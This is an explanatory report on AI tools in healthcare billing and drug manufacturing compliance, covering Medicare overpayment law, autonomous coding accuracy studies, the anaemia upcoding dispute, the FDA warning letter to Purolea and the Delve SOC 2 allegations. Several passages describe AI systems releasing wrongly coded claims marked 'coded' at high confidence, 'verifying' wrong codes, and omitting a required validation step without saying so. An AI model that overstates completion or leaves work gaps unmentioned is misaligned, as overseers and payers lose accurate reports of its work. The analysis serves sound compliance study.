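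The previous test was stricter because, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reporting and returning of overpayments* (2023), a provider also counted as having identified an overpayment if it should have found it through "reasonable diligence". National Law Review's *CMS's Revised Medicare Overpayment Rule* (2026) explains that the change removes the concern that ordinary negligence alone could start the 60 days. The change therefore reduces the risk for a hospital that carelessly overlooks an agent's errors, but not for one that deliberately avoids looking for them.

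One wrong code from an agent often means there are others, and the rule gives providers time to look for them. If a hospital conducts a timely, good-faith investigation into related overpayments, the rule suspends the repayment deadline until the hospital has calculated the total, or until 180 days after it identified the first overpayment, whichever comes sooner. For example, a hospital that confirms on 1 March that its agent overcoded a visit normally has until 30 April to repay, unless a later cost-report deadline applies. If it investigates properly, the suspension can last until 28 August. The duty to repay covers any overpayment that the hospital identifies within six years of receiving it.

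An overpayment that a provider keeps after the deadline becomes an obligation under the False Claims Act, so an innocent billing error can turn into a violation. In an older case described by the National Law Review, the government alleged that a computer glitch led New York hospitals operated by Continuum Health Partners to bill Medicaid for services they had also billed to an insurer. After the state comptroller's office pointed out a few of these claims, Continuum investigated and found more than 900 that might be wrong. The government sued over the alleged failure to return the money rather than over the glitch itself.

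The same could happen with an agent. If a hospital's staff correct one bill after a patient complains, and can see that the agent made the same mistake on other bills, they may have learned enough to start the 60-day period. Reducing that patient's bill would not end the hospital's duty to Medicare.

### What The Villages gained by reporting itself

The Villages Health System, a group of medical practices in a Florida retirement community, reported its own wrong diagnosis codes. In August 2026 the Justice Department announced a $541.5 million settlement with the group. The *Settlement Agreement* attributes the coding changes to employees and does not mention AI.

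The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare run by private insurers. According to WilmerHale's *Recent DOJ Settlements Highlight False Claims Act Scrutiny of Medicare Advantage Providers* (2026), the government pays these insurers a fixed monthly amount for each patient, and more for patients with more serious diagnoses. The insurers pay the doctors, sometimes as a percentage of the insurer's payment from the government. Under a percentage contract, an extra diagnosis can increase the income of both the insurer and the practice.

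The Villages did not admit liability, but it does not dispute the main facts. Between 2020 and 2024, its employees added diagnoses to patients' records after the visit, sometimes more than a year later. A doctor had to accept each addition before it became final. If the patient's own doctor had left, another doctor decided. In one programme, called "Sprints", employees sent their suggestions only to doctors who had already indicated they were willing to use the diagnosis.

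The doctors' approval did not prevent a large number of bad codes. An outside consultant examined the records of 100 patients from each of four years and found that 28.6% of the diagnoses in 2020 lacked support, rising to 50.7% in 2024. In some records, the only support for a diagnosis of defective platelets, which help blood to clot, was a note that the patient took a drug such as aspirin. The samples were not limited to the added diagnoses, so these percentages do not measure how often doctors approved a bad suggestion. They are still a warning to any hospital that plans to rely on doctors to quickly approve codes that an agent proposes.

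The Villages hired outside lawyers to investigate in August 2024, ended both practices and reported the problem to the inspector general that December. The consultant estimated that the insurers had received $416 million for unsupported codes and had passed $361 million of it to The Villages. The settlement is 1.3 times the $416 million, while triple damages on that amount would have been about $1.25 billion, before any penalties. The Act lets a court reduce triple damages for some defendants who come forward, but never below double, so The Villages settled for less than the minimum under that provision.

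According to the agreement, The Villages received credit for disclosure, cooperation and correcting the problem. Under its guidelines, the Justice Department considers how prompt, complete and useful a company's help is, according to WilmerHale. The inspector general also agreed not to use its discretionary power to exclude The Villages over this conduct once the government received the full settlement amount. UCHealth, whose case began with a whistleblower, paid twice its restitution amount and did not receive that promise.

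Self-disclosure may explain only part of the difference. The Villages filed for bankruptcy in July 2025, partly because it could not afford the repayments it expected to owe, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Villages Health System $541.5 Million Settlement* (2026). The government may have accepted a lower multiple because it doubted it could collect more. UCHealth also refused oversight, which was the stated reason for keeping open the option of excluding it from federal health programs.

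The Villages may itself pay far less than $541.5 million, because the settlement gives the government a claim in the bankruptcy, where it will share the available money with other creditors. Any money the insurers return for the same codes reduces that claim. Barnes & Thornburg reports separate settlements of about $125.5 million with UnitedHealthcare and $21.1 million with Florida Blue. The agreement does not protect individuals or rule out criminal charges.

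A company can sometimes receive credit for cooperation even after someone else has reported it. Monogram Health, which provides care in patients' homes, received such credit in a $2.4 million settlement in August 2026, although one of its former doctors had sued it in 2022. WilmerHale notes that the Justice Department did not specify what Monogram had done to earn it.

To report the problem, The Villages had to estimate how much money was involved. Its consultant checked samples and projected the results across all the patients. A hospital reporting an agent's errors would need a similar estimate, so it would have to know which codes the agent had assigned and when the agent's software had changed.

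## Autonomous medical coding: claims released without a human coder

UCHealth's software counted how often staff checked a patient's vital signs. Newer products choose codes by reading the doctor's notes. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the office that audits federal spending for Congress, reports wide use of tools that suggest codes for a human coder to review. It adds that newer tools can assign the codes themselves, which could make coders faster or replace them. In autonomous coding, the software releases at least some claims without a human coder reviewing them.

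### One emergency visit

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with a cough, a fever and an abscess on his arm. The doctor writes "rule out pneumonia", orders a chest X-ray and plans to cut open and drain the abscess. The X-ray shows clear lungs and the abscess bursts on its own, so the doctor cancels the procedure. Two hours after the patient goes home, the doctor records all this in an addendum, a later addition to the note.

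The software reads the note, assigns codes for the diagnoses and procedures, and gives each code a confidence score. Each system has a required confidence level, according to Elion, which publishes buyer's guides to health technology. If a score falls below that level, or a code breaks one of the system's rules, the note goes to a human coder. Otherwise the software marks the visit "coded" and releases the claim.

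The correct claim lists the abscess, the cough and the fever. The software could easily bill for pneumonia and a drainage instead, for example if it read the note before the addendum arrived. 3M's *What is autonomous coding*, a vendor's article, warns that new and changed documents have to go back through the coding process. Without the addendum, the software has to recognize that "plan to drain" describes an intention.

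How to code a "rule out" diagnosis depends on whether the patient was admitted. Under the official US coding guidelines, coders should not report an uncertain diagnosis for an outpatient, which includes most emergency patients, and should code the symptoms instead. If an inpatient's diagnosis is still uncertain at discharge, coders should generally report it as if it were confirmed. Software that ignored every "rule out" would therefore miscode some inpatient stays.

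A high confidence score doesn't protect the hospital from any of this. The score may largely reflect how closely the note resembles earlier notes that carried the pneumonia code, and a note with a cough, a fever, a chest X-ray and the word "pneumonia" would match well. The software could release the claim at 97% confidence and report it as "coded". That would be a false completion claim because the addendum contradicts the codes, but a state check would find every field filled in.

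The same weaknesses can cost the hospital money. If the addendum had recorded that the doctor did drain the abscess, software that missed the addendum would have left the procedure off the bill.

### What independent tests found

GAO found few independent studies of these tools' accuracy. One of the more informative tests, *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026), covers only diagnosis codes. The researchers gave six language models hospital discharge summaries and tools for searching the official code books, then compared the agents' codes with those that professional coders had assigned. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, matched the coders on 56% of the codes it submitted. The worst two matched on 36%.

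Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines the share of submitted codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the software submits. If a patient should have ten codes and the software submits eight, of which six are correct, the two shares are 75% and 60%, and the F1 score is 0.67.

Yock and colleagues calculated F1 separately for common and rare codes, and again for codes describing injuries and their causes. They also tested two other designs: an older classifier trained on the same hospital's records, and CodeSeeker, which Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues designed to take a language model through a fixed series of steps (*Code Like Humans*, 2025).

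| System | Common codes | Rare codes | Common injury-related codes | Rare injury-related codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifier | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| CodeSeeker with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

CodeSeeker looks like the best choice except for injuries, which need several codes that belong together. For example, if a woman breaks her wrist falling off a ladder at home, the coder records the fracture, the fall and the place. CodeSeeker's fixed steps almost never produced the full set. The free-running agents did better, but 66% to 86% of the injury-related codes they missed, depending on the type, had never come up in any of their searches. Someone reading only the submitted list could not tell that a search was missing.

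The agent had "verified" between 74% and 95% of the wrong codes before submitting them. Verifying meant opening the code's official entry, which confirms that the code exists and gives the rules for using it. The agent still had to judge whether the code fitted the patient's condition, and it got that judgment wrong. A manager could therefore trust a log full of verified codes more than they should.

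These scores probably understate the performance of systems a hospital could buy today. The models tested have newer successors and had no special training in medical coding. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), an older model's F1 score rose from 0.18 to above 0.70 after training on synthetic notes. The coders' answers in Yock and colleagues' data also include conditions that the notes don't mention, so some of the agents' apparent errors may not be errors.

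### What an accuracy rate hides

GAO repeats one developer's claim of more than 95% accuracy at a group of five hospitals. That figure could be the share of codes or the share of charts that are correct, and the difference is large. If each code has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, about 60% of charts with ten codes would be entirely correct. The real share would probably be higher because errors tend to cluster in difficult charts, but a hospital that heard "95%" might expect one faulty claim in twenty and get several times that.

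The choice of charts matters as much. Suppose software releases the 400 simplest of 1,000 charts and gets 98% of them right. A manager who lowers the confidence threshold to release 800 should not expect the same accuracy, because the additional charts are harder.

The few hospital results in circulation are weak evidence of accuracy. ASP RCM Solutions' *Autonomous medical coding*, a billing company's blog post, reports that insurers denied 0.33% of the radiology claims that CodaMetrix software coded alone at OHSU, an academic hospital in Oregon, and that denials were about 70% lower than with manual coding. But the software coded only the charts it could code with high confidence, which presumably left people with the harder ones. Insurers also seldom compare a claim with the doctor's note, so they may pay claims that are coded wrongly.

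Someone also has to decide which codes are correct, and experts disagree. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, cites a test on 200 brain and spine scan reports in which specialists' agreement on the codes ranged from 0.39 to 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Reviewers who see the software's codes first may agree with them more often than they would have alone, which would raise the software's measured accuracy.

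Finally, a test can use easier material than the job does. In *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, a peer-reviewed 2025 study, models trained on 74,260 codes and their descriptions reached 97% exact matches. On real clinical notes, even after further training, the exact-match rate was 69.2%. The model found the right category in 87.2% of cases, so in 18% it chose the wrong code within the right category.

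A vendor's figures can be false as well as selective. Texas's attorney general concluded that Pieces Technologies, a healthcare AI company, had published false and misleading measures of its products' accuracy, according to a law firm's guide, *Avoiding False Claims Act Landmines in AI-Assisted Coding and Medical Billing* (Ruttinger, 2025). The company settled, so no court ruled on that conclusion, and the case did not concern billing codes.

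### Low confidence and high cost

Sending the charts a coding model is least confident about to people may do little to protect a hospital's money. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, simulated this approach with older coding models on nearly 20,000 hospital stays. They weighted each error by the typical payment for stays in which the code appears.

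When people reviewed the 20% of stays with the lowest confidence scores, weighted errors fell by 19.7%, about the same as the 20.0% reduction from reviewing stays chosen at random. Reviewing the 20% with the highest estimated financial risk reduced them by 43.2%. The confidence scores were accurate in that codes scored at 90% were right about 90% of the time. But they carried no information about cost, so the codes with the lowest scores were not necessarily the most expensive ones.

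The simulation assumed that reviewers fix every error they see. When Chen and colleagues assumed that reviewers miss 30% of errors, the 43.2% fell to 30.2%, which is still better than random review with perfect reviewers. The financial measure is indirect. When Chen and colleagues removed codes one at a time and recalculated the payment category under the US system, only 6 of the 20 codes tested ever changed the category.

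In their results, the best model missed about 138,000 codes that human coders had assigned and added about 103,000 that they had not. The largest group of added codes was spread almost evenly between low-paying and high-paying stays. These models showed no tendency to upcode, which means billing a code that pays more than the medical record supports. A product tuned to find "missed revenue" could behave differently.

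### The anaemia dispute

Insurers say their costs are already rising because of hospitals' AI tools. Insurers usually pay for a hospital stay according to its diagnosis-related group, and a secondary diagnosis, such as anaemia after heavy bleeding, can move the stay into a group with a higher payment. In Chen and colleagues' test, removing the anaemia diagnosis changed the payment group for 8.6% of the stays that had it.

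*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) examined claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. At hospitals where this diagnosis was growing fastest among women giving birth, it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity stays, while blood transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. At the other hospitals, the diagnosis rose from 7.9% to 8.2% of maternity stays.

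The first group started well below the second, so part of the rise could be hospitals recording anaemia they used to overlook, but that can't easily explain why the first group ended well above the second. Transfusions are also an imperfect test, because doctors can treat milder anaemia with iron. The strongest evidence comes from one insurer's audit of a hospital group where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% of maternity stays to 23.5%. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the clinical criteria. However, the insurer chose an extreme example and used its own doctor, and the study doesn't say how many charts the audit covered.

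None of this shows that software assigned the codes. Wennberg and colleagues infer AI's role from timing and from a late 2024 survey of 43 non-profit hospitals, 45% of which were testing or fully deploying autonomous coding. They also cite research showing that hospitals' codes were already moving upwards years earlier, when people assigned them.

In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association put the extra cost to its member insurers from hospitals' use of AI coding tools at $942 million between 2023 and 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that about 70% of that came from secondary diagnoses, some of which software can identify from a single laboratory result. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports that Razia Hashmi, the association's head of clinical affairs, accepted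 that some of the new codes may be correct but thought upcoding more likely.

Vendors reply that their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Hospitals say that patients are sicker and that simpler cases have moved out of hospital wards (American Hospital Association, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity*). Both could be partly right. But an ageing population would affect neighbouring hospitals similarly, and use of the anaemia code across all stays barely changed at other hospitals in the audited group's market.

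A blind recoding of a few hundred charts from before and after a hospital installed the software would come much closer to settling the question. Insurers hold the claims and hospitals hold the charts, so neither side can easily do this without the other.

### How insurers and the government respond

Some insurers use software that automatically replaces a high-level code with a lower-paying one without anyone reading the medical record, according to the American Hospital Association, and the hospital must appeal to get the difference. The association says insurers often reverse these decisions. If so, hospitals with accurate codes are losing money, at least until they appeal, because other hospitals inflate theirs. When the hospital's coding is also automated, its software and the insurer's can assign different codes to the same visit without anyone reading the note.

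Medicare can also reduce the financial incentive to add a code. From October 2026, it no longer counts certain diagnoses as complications that raise the payment for a stay, according to AHIMA's *CMS Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* (2026). The change applies whether a person or a program chose the code.

Medicare's Fraud Prevention System searches all traditional Medicare claims for unusual billing patterns before payment, according to ICD10monitor's *The Algorithm Coded Claim*, by the consultant Frank Cohen. Cohen argues that autonomous coding is especially likely to be flagged because software repeats its mistakes, which creates a pattern, while the mistakes of different human coders look like noise. The system doesn't look for AI itself, since a claim form doesn't record who or what chose the codes. It would also miss an error shared by every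 hospital using the same product if that error had become normal.

No public enforcement case appears to involve codes that an AI agent assigned and released on its own. The closest is still the UCHealth case, which involved a fixed rule.

### What the rules require

The binding rules apply to the claim a hospital submits. The hospital can be held liable under the False Claims Act if the claim is false, must return any overpayment, and must follow the official coding guidelines. Ruttinger reports that CMS, the Medicare agency, has said that using AI doesn't change who is accountable for accuracy. None of these rules appears to require a human coder to approve each code, so a hospital may release claims without human review if it accepts responsibility for them.

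CMS may go further, though its February 2026 request for public comment creates no duties. The request covers fraud controls, including the use of AI in hospital billing and in Medicare Advantage coding, as Baker Donelson's *CMS Signals Expanded Anti-Fraud Enforcement Through CRUSH Initiative* explains.

The health department's inspector general published compliance guidance for Medicare Advantage the same month. According to HCC Buddy's *OIG's first MA compliance guidance since 1999 names AI EHR prompts*, the practices the guidance regards as abusive include using AI-generated prompts that ask doctors to add diagnoses that raise payments. The guidance is advisory, but the government may refer to it in audits and enforcement (Kusserow, 2026, *OIG Issues New Medicare Advantage Compliance Program Guidance*).

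AHIMA and AAPC are the two main professional bodies for medical coders. AHIMA helps approve the official coding guidelines, and under its ethical standards, coders should report only what the record supports. Neither body seems to have set a standard for when software may release a claim without human review. The American Hospital Association calls human validation "essential" but doesn't specify whether people should check every chart or only a sample.

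Compliance advisers disagree about how much human review is needed. RACmonitor's *Avoiding AI-Driven Upcoding* recommends that a coder review every code the AI suggests, which would rule out autonomous coding. Ruttinger suggests coder sign-off only for higher-severity codes. Cohen wants human review that is more than a rubber stamp, and monitoring by people who don't run the software.

### Checks before and after release

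Hospitals and their advisers have several checks to choose from, and no single one would catch everything in the emergency visit.

| Check | What it would do for the man with the abscess | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Run the software on past charts before launch | Show whether it codes "rule out" as a diagnosis | Doesn't cover later software updates |
| Hold the bill for a few days | Give the addendum time to arrive | Useless unless the software reads the note again |
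| Search notes for phrases such as "rule out" and "history of" | Send the pneumonia code to a coder | Misses the drainage that never happened |
| Coder sign-off for high-severity codes | Catch the pneumonia if the hospital ranks it as severe | Lets small, frequent errors through |
| Review of unusual billing patterns | Reveal a rise in drainages across many visits | Can't detect one wrong bill |

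Comparing the mix of codes before and after launch, as RACmonitor advises, takes little work and covers every claim. But a rise in anaemia codes could mean better records or worse coding, so someone still has to read the charts. The mix can stay the same even when individual claims are wrong, for example if the software wrongly adds a pneumonia code to one patient's claim and omits it from another's.

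Cohen argues that a random sample of 30 or 50 charts can't reveal a subtle error spread over tens of thousands of visits. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a hospital with limited staff should devote some of its review to high-value claims, whatever their confidence scores. It still needs to review some random charts to find errors in the claims it considers safe.

Reviewers also need the full record, because a coder who sees only the released codes and the software's summary may miss the addendum and approve the drainage. RACmonitor recommends a log of who accepted or changed each suggestion. The hospital should also record which version of the note the software read. Otherwise it can't tell whether the software misread the note or the addendum was added later.

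### Is a human coder any better?

The best argument for releasing claims without review is that human coders make many mistakes too. Chen and colleagues cite error rates of 3% to 30%, depending on the complexity of the case, and agreement between coders as low as 60% to 80% on complex charts. In the radiology review, manual accuracy ranges from 50% to 98%. Software is faster and, if well designed, treats similar notes more consistently than a group of coders. The developer that GAO quotes says its product saved the five-hospital group's emergency departments more than $1 million a year.

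Human review may add less than it seems to. At The Villages, doctors approved diagnoses that the records didn't support. A coder who has to approve hundreds of mostly correct charts a day will probably start to approve them after only skimming them. A hospital might do better to let the software code simple X-ray reports on its own and give its coders more time for complicated stays.

Comparing error rates doesn't account for how errors are caught or how far they spread. A human coder who is unsure whether the doctor drained the abscess can ask, and one who spots a bad rule can complain, as UCHealth's coders allegedly did. A faulty software update also affects more charts than a careless coder does, because it reaches every hospital that installs it.

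Published accuracy figures can't show whether the software codes as well as a particular hospital's coders, because they usually compare people and software that coded different charts. A hospital could give its coders and the software the same few hundred visits, have experienced coders judge the answers without knowing which came from the software, and count the overbilled and underbilled dollars separately. It could then release claims without a human coder for the kinds of visit where the software does at least as well, and repeat the test after each software update.

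## Purolea: a drug maker that let AI agents write its compliance documents

Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, which usually contain highly diluted substances. It used AI agents to write the paperwork that federal rules require of a drug factory. A reviewer who doubts a billing code can compare it with the doctor's note, but there was no original record to check Purolea's documents against.

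Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, spent three days at Purolea in October 2025. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, describes what they found. This case involves AI agents directly, unlike the UCHealth settlement. The facts are the agency's findings, which it did not have to prove in court before sending the letter.

### What the inspectors found

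The owner told the inspectors that Purolea used AI agents to help it comply with FDA's rules. The agents created specifications (the limits a drug must meet), procedures, and the master records that staff follow to make a batch. According to FDA, the firm failed to review these documents for accuracy and compliance.

The inspectors also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, the gathering of evidence that a manufacturing process will reliably produce an acceptable product. When they told the owner that the law required this, she said she hadn't known, because the agent had never told her. *FDA's First cGMP Enforcement Action On AI Misuse In Drug Manufacturing* (Hotha, 2026) and *What You're Not Told by AI* (Hubmayr) both quote the firm as saying "The AI never told us it was required", but FDA's letter only paraphrases the owner. FDA also redacted what was probably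 the agent's name.

Most of the letter concerns other problems. The inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and a loading-bay door that opened the production area to the outdoors. Purolea released drugs without testing them for harmful microbes. It did not adequately test its ingredients, including some of a kind that has caused fatal poisonings when contaminated. It also sold products for shingles and genital herpes that FDA had never approved. FDA would probably have sent a warning letter about these problems even if people had written all of Purolea's documents. The AI finding takes up three paragraphs, after the last of three numbered manufacturing violations. FDA did not report any harm to patients.

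Another violation suggests that Purolea trusted reports too easily in general. It relied on certificates of its suppliers' own test results without establishing that those results were reliable. *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (eCFR, 1978), which sets out the federal manufacturing rules, allows a manufacturer to accept such a certificate only if it tests the ingredient's identity itself and periodically validates the supplier's results. A firm could apply much the same rule to an AI agent's reports.

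### The quality unit

A US drug manufacturer must have a quality unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. Under section 211.22 of the rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, the unit must also approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. FDA cited Purolea under this section for failing to review what the AI agents had written.

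Section 211.100, the other rule FDA cited in the AI finding, requires written procedures for production. The relevant departments draft and approve them, and the quality unit must then review and approve them. Staff must follow the procedures, document each step as they perform it, and justify any departure.

A drug procedure therefore needs a sign-off before anyone uses it, whether a person or an agent drafted it. FDA told Purolea that if it resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorized person from the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

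### When silence looks like completeness

The FDA does not allege that the agent called the set of documents complete, so the case doesn't show a false completion claim. The owner seems to have assumed that the agent would have told her if the law required anything else.

Whether the agent left an undisclosed gap depends on what she asked for. The missing validation was unfinished work that the agent should have disclosed if she asked for everything FDA requires, but not if she asked only for a mixing procedure and got one. FDA's letter gives only her general purpose, which was to comply with the rules.

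Her account is also the only public evidence of what the agent left out, and she gave it to inspectors who had just found a violation. A record of her exchanges with the agent might show that it did mention validation and she overlooked it.

If she was right, the agent's log might not have revealed the problem. The OverclaimBench researchers could compare each log with a fixed set of files, but Purolea's agent may have completed every document anyone asked for, and its log wouldn't show that a task was missing if nobody had assigned it.

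Checking each document for accuracy would not have helped much either. Suppose an agent writes the documents for a skin cream that staff mix in a 50-kilogram tank for 20 minutes. A reviewer confirms that the ingredients match the formula, the tank is the right size, and the batch record has a space for start and finish times, and finds no errors. But nobody has made trial batches and tested samples from different parts of the tank to see whether 20 minutes is long enough to spread the active ingredient evenly. If it isn't, some tubes will be too strong and others too weak, even if the staff follow every instruction and sign every box.

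Such an omission can be harder to notice in a well-written document. BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) points out that a production record can omit a required check and still read fluently. Hubmayr connects this with automation bias, which is plausible, but FDA did not investigate how carefully the owner read the documents or why she trusted them.

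An agent that drafted a procedure from section 211.100 alone could easily leave out this requirement, because the section never uses the word "validation". It says that a firm's procedures must include all the requirements in the same part of the rules, and one of those, in section 211.110, is to "validate the performance" of processes that could make the product vary. FDA's *Process Validation Requirements for Drug Products and Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients*, a policy guide mainly about drugs that need approval before sale, states that the two sections together require validation.

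A person could have made the same mistake. Xu, an FDA assessor, lists problems with process validation among the agency's most frequent inspection findings in *Regulatory Expectations on Lifecyle Approach to Process Validation*. Purolea might have skipped validation without AI, especially since it also skipped basic microbial tests. The letter shows that the owner blamed the agent for her ignorance of the rule, but it can't show that she would have known the rule without the agent.

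### Checking against an independent list

A reviewer can find a missing requirement by starting with the rules instead of the documents and asking for evidence that the firm has met each requirement. A short list for Purolea might have looked like this.

| Requirement | Evidence to ask for | What FDA found |
|---|---|---|
| Quality unit approves procedures and specifications (211.22) | A dated approval from a named person | No adequate review of the AI-written documents |
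| Firm tests its ingredients (211.84) | Laboratory results for each delivery | Inadequate testing |
| Firm validates its process (211.100 and 211.110) | Test results from trial batches | No validation before distribution |
| Firm tests each batch for harmful microbes where necessary (211.165) | Laboratory results for each batch | No such tests before release |
| Quality unit reviews batch records before release (211.22) | A signature dated before the batch left | Quality unit did not ensure this |

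The third row would have exposed the missing validation, however good the other documents were. The evidence has to include test results, because an agent can write a validation plan in a minute even if no one has made a trial batch. A state check that only confirms that a file called "validation" exists would pass with just the plan.

The list also has to come from a source other than the agent that wrote the documents. If the agent missed the validation requirement when it drafted the procedures, it may well omit it from a checklist too. *Won't Get Fooled Again*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, draws this lesson from the letter and warns that companies cannot rely on AI agents to identify the requirements that apply to them.

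Someone who knows the rules must still adapt the list to the product. For example, most drugs must carry an expiry date, but the rules exempt homeopathic ones. A firm without that knowledge can hire a consultant, as FDA advised Purolea to do. The rules require consultants to have suitable training or experience. The firm must also record their names and qualifications, but an AI agent that gives the same advice has no qualifications to record.

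An article in BioPharm International suggests gathering approved source documents before an agent starts writing, including the validation report if one exists. This could also have worked at Purolea, because anyone looking for that report would have found that it didn't exist. One of the article's two authors runs GxPilot, a vendor, but following the advice doesn't require buying anything.

FDA's own remedy is less certain to catch this kind of failure, because a person can review everything an agent produces and still not think of what it left out. The agency expects the reviewer to confirm that documents comply with the rules. A reviewer who knew section 211.100 well would look for validation, but apparently nobody at Purolea did. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, told Eglovitch (2026, *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*) that the mistakes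 seemed so basic as to suggest that nobody at the company knew enough to see when the AI was wrong.

### What happened to the firm and its products

By the time FDA sent the letter, Purolea had stopped making drugs and had promised to stop distributing them. Some of its products were still on the market and had not expired, and without the missing tests, Purolea had little evidence that they were safe. FDA asked the firm how it would verify that these products met their specifications. It also told the firm to act quickly if complaints or tests revealed a problem, and to recall products if necessary.

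The letter imposed no fine. It gave the firm 15 working days to reply and warned that FDA could seize products or seek a court order if the firm did not correct the violations. Purolea must notify the agency before it makes drugs again, and FDA recommended that the consultant first audit the whole operation.

FDA held the owner responsible and made no finding against the agent's developer. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green write in National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) that a manufacturer in this position might sue the developer, for instance for misrepresenting what its product could do. The claim would probably depend on what the developer had promised. Richardson guessed that Purolea had used an ordinary commercial tool, and the maker of a general-purpose chatbot may have promised nothing about drug regulations.

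Lawyers generally told other companies that they could keep using AI if qualified people checked its work. DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) advises them to record how and when the quality unit reviewed each output, and to cover compliance in their contracts with AI vendors. Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* adds that companies are responsible for an AI system's omissions as well as its errors. Asa Waldstein, who chairs the American Herbal Products Association's AI committee, proposed a more practical test in NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026): staff should be able to explain what is in a quality document and why it is there.

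Hotha is concerned about companies that pay others to make or test their drugs. Such a company remains responsible for the drug's quality but may not know that its contractor uses AI to write specifications. Hotha recommends that contracts require contractors to disclose this use and allow the company to audit it.

### An old duty or a new one?

FDA cited Purolea under sections 211.22 and 211.100, which date from 1978. Hubmayr and BioPharm International both conclude that the agency applied an existing standard. Hotha agrees, but also describes AI misuse as a "stand-alone" deficiency because FDA gave it its own heading. The heading is new, but the violation is a failure to review documents, and FDA could have cited the firm in the same way if a temporary worker had written them.

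The phrase "any output or recommendations" has a less clear basis in the old rules. Section 211.22 requires the quality unit to approve procedures and specifications. If an employee asks an agent whether a test is necessary and the agent says no, that answer is not a procedure or a specification. Read literally, the phrase means FDA now expects the quality unit to clear that answer too.

Epstein Becker Green's lawyers consider this the most consequential statement in the letter, because FDA did not explain how much review is enough. If people must check every output equally closely, even a very reliable agent will save them little time. The lawyers suggest that firms might review less as a tool proves more reliable, but they expect quality staff to be reluctant while they could be blamed for a violation.

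An existing rule, Section 211.68, supports the lawyers' suggestion. It requires manufacturers to check the data and records that go into and come out of their computer systems, and the amount of checking depends on the system's complexity and reliability. FDA did not cite this section in the letter. It could apply the section to AI agents, but an agent with a good record of writing accurate procedures might still fail to mention missing ones.

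The warning letter to Purolea didn't change the regulations for everyone, but FDA has since repeated its position more broadly. The National Law Review article in May 2026 quoted Michael Davis, acting director of the agency's drug centre, as saying that an "expert" from the quality unit must clear an agent's output before anyone acts on it. In the letter, FDA had asked only for an "authorized" person. The change matters in a case like Purolea's, where the owner had the authority to approve a procedure but did not know what was missing.

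NutraIngredients counted the letter as FDA's fourth to mention AI and the first to detail the use of AI in quality systems. According to Morgan Lewis, the earlier letters concerned whether AI products were medical devices. No later letter appears to cite a drug maker for manufacturing records that an agent wrote.

FDA may issue more detailed guidance. ECA Academy's *FDA Guidance Plans for 2026* reports that the drug centre's 2026 plans included guidance on AI and quality in manufacturing, though FDA is not obliged to publish it. In July the centre added a planned guideline on how to make sure AI-based software used in drug manufacturing works properly, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions and more*. DLA Piper also points companies to FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI, but BioPharm International notes that it was not written for manufacturing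 documents and is not yet in force.

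## Delve: disputed compliance reports and the auditors who signed them

Only Purolea's own staff had to approve its documents, but a company that stores other firms' data has to convince outsiders that its security works. In the US it often does this with a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses its controls over security and related matters. In March 2026 an anonymous author using the name DeepDelver accused Delve, a compliance software company, of giving hundreds of customers reports that contained an auditor's conclusions before any auditor had examined the evidence. Delve denies this, and the allegations remain unproved.

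Delve advertised its product as agentic AI, but the dispute is mostly about templates and whether the accountants who signed the reports had tested anything.

### Who writes a SOC 2 report

Suppose a hospital wants to hire an outside payroll company. It can't inspect the company's servers, so it asks for a SOC 2 report. A certified public accountant (CPA) examines the company's controls, such as promptly closing the accounts of employees who leave, and gives an opinion on them in the report. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, often three months to a year.

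Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA, the accountants' institute, explains in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 is an examination, though companies often call it a certification. It gives the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts, and state law allows only licensed CPAs to perform it. The examination can cover any combination of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, so two companies with the same "SOC 2" badge may have had very different examinations.

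In the report, the company describes its system, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor writes the opinion and, in a Type II report, also lists the test of each control and its result.

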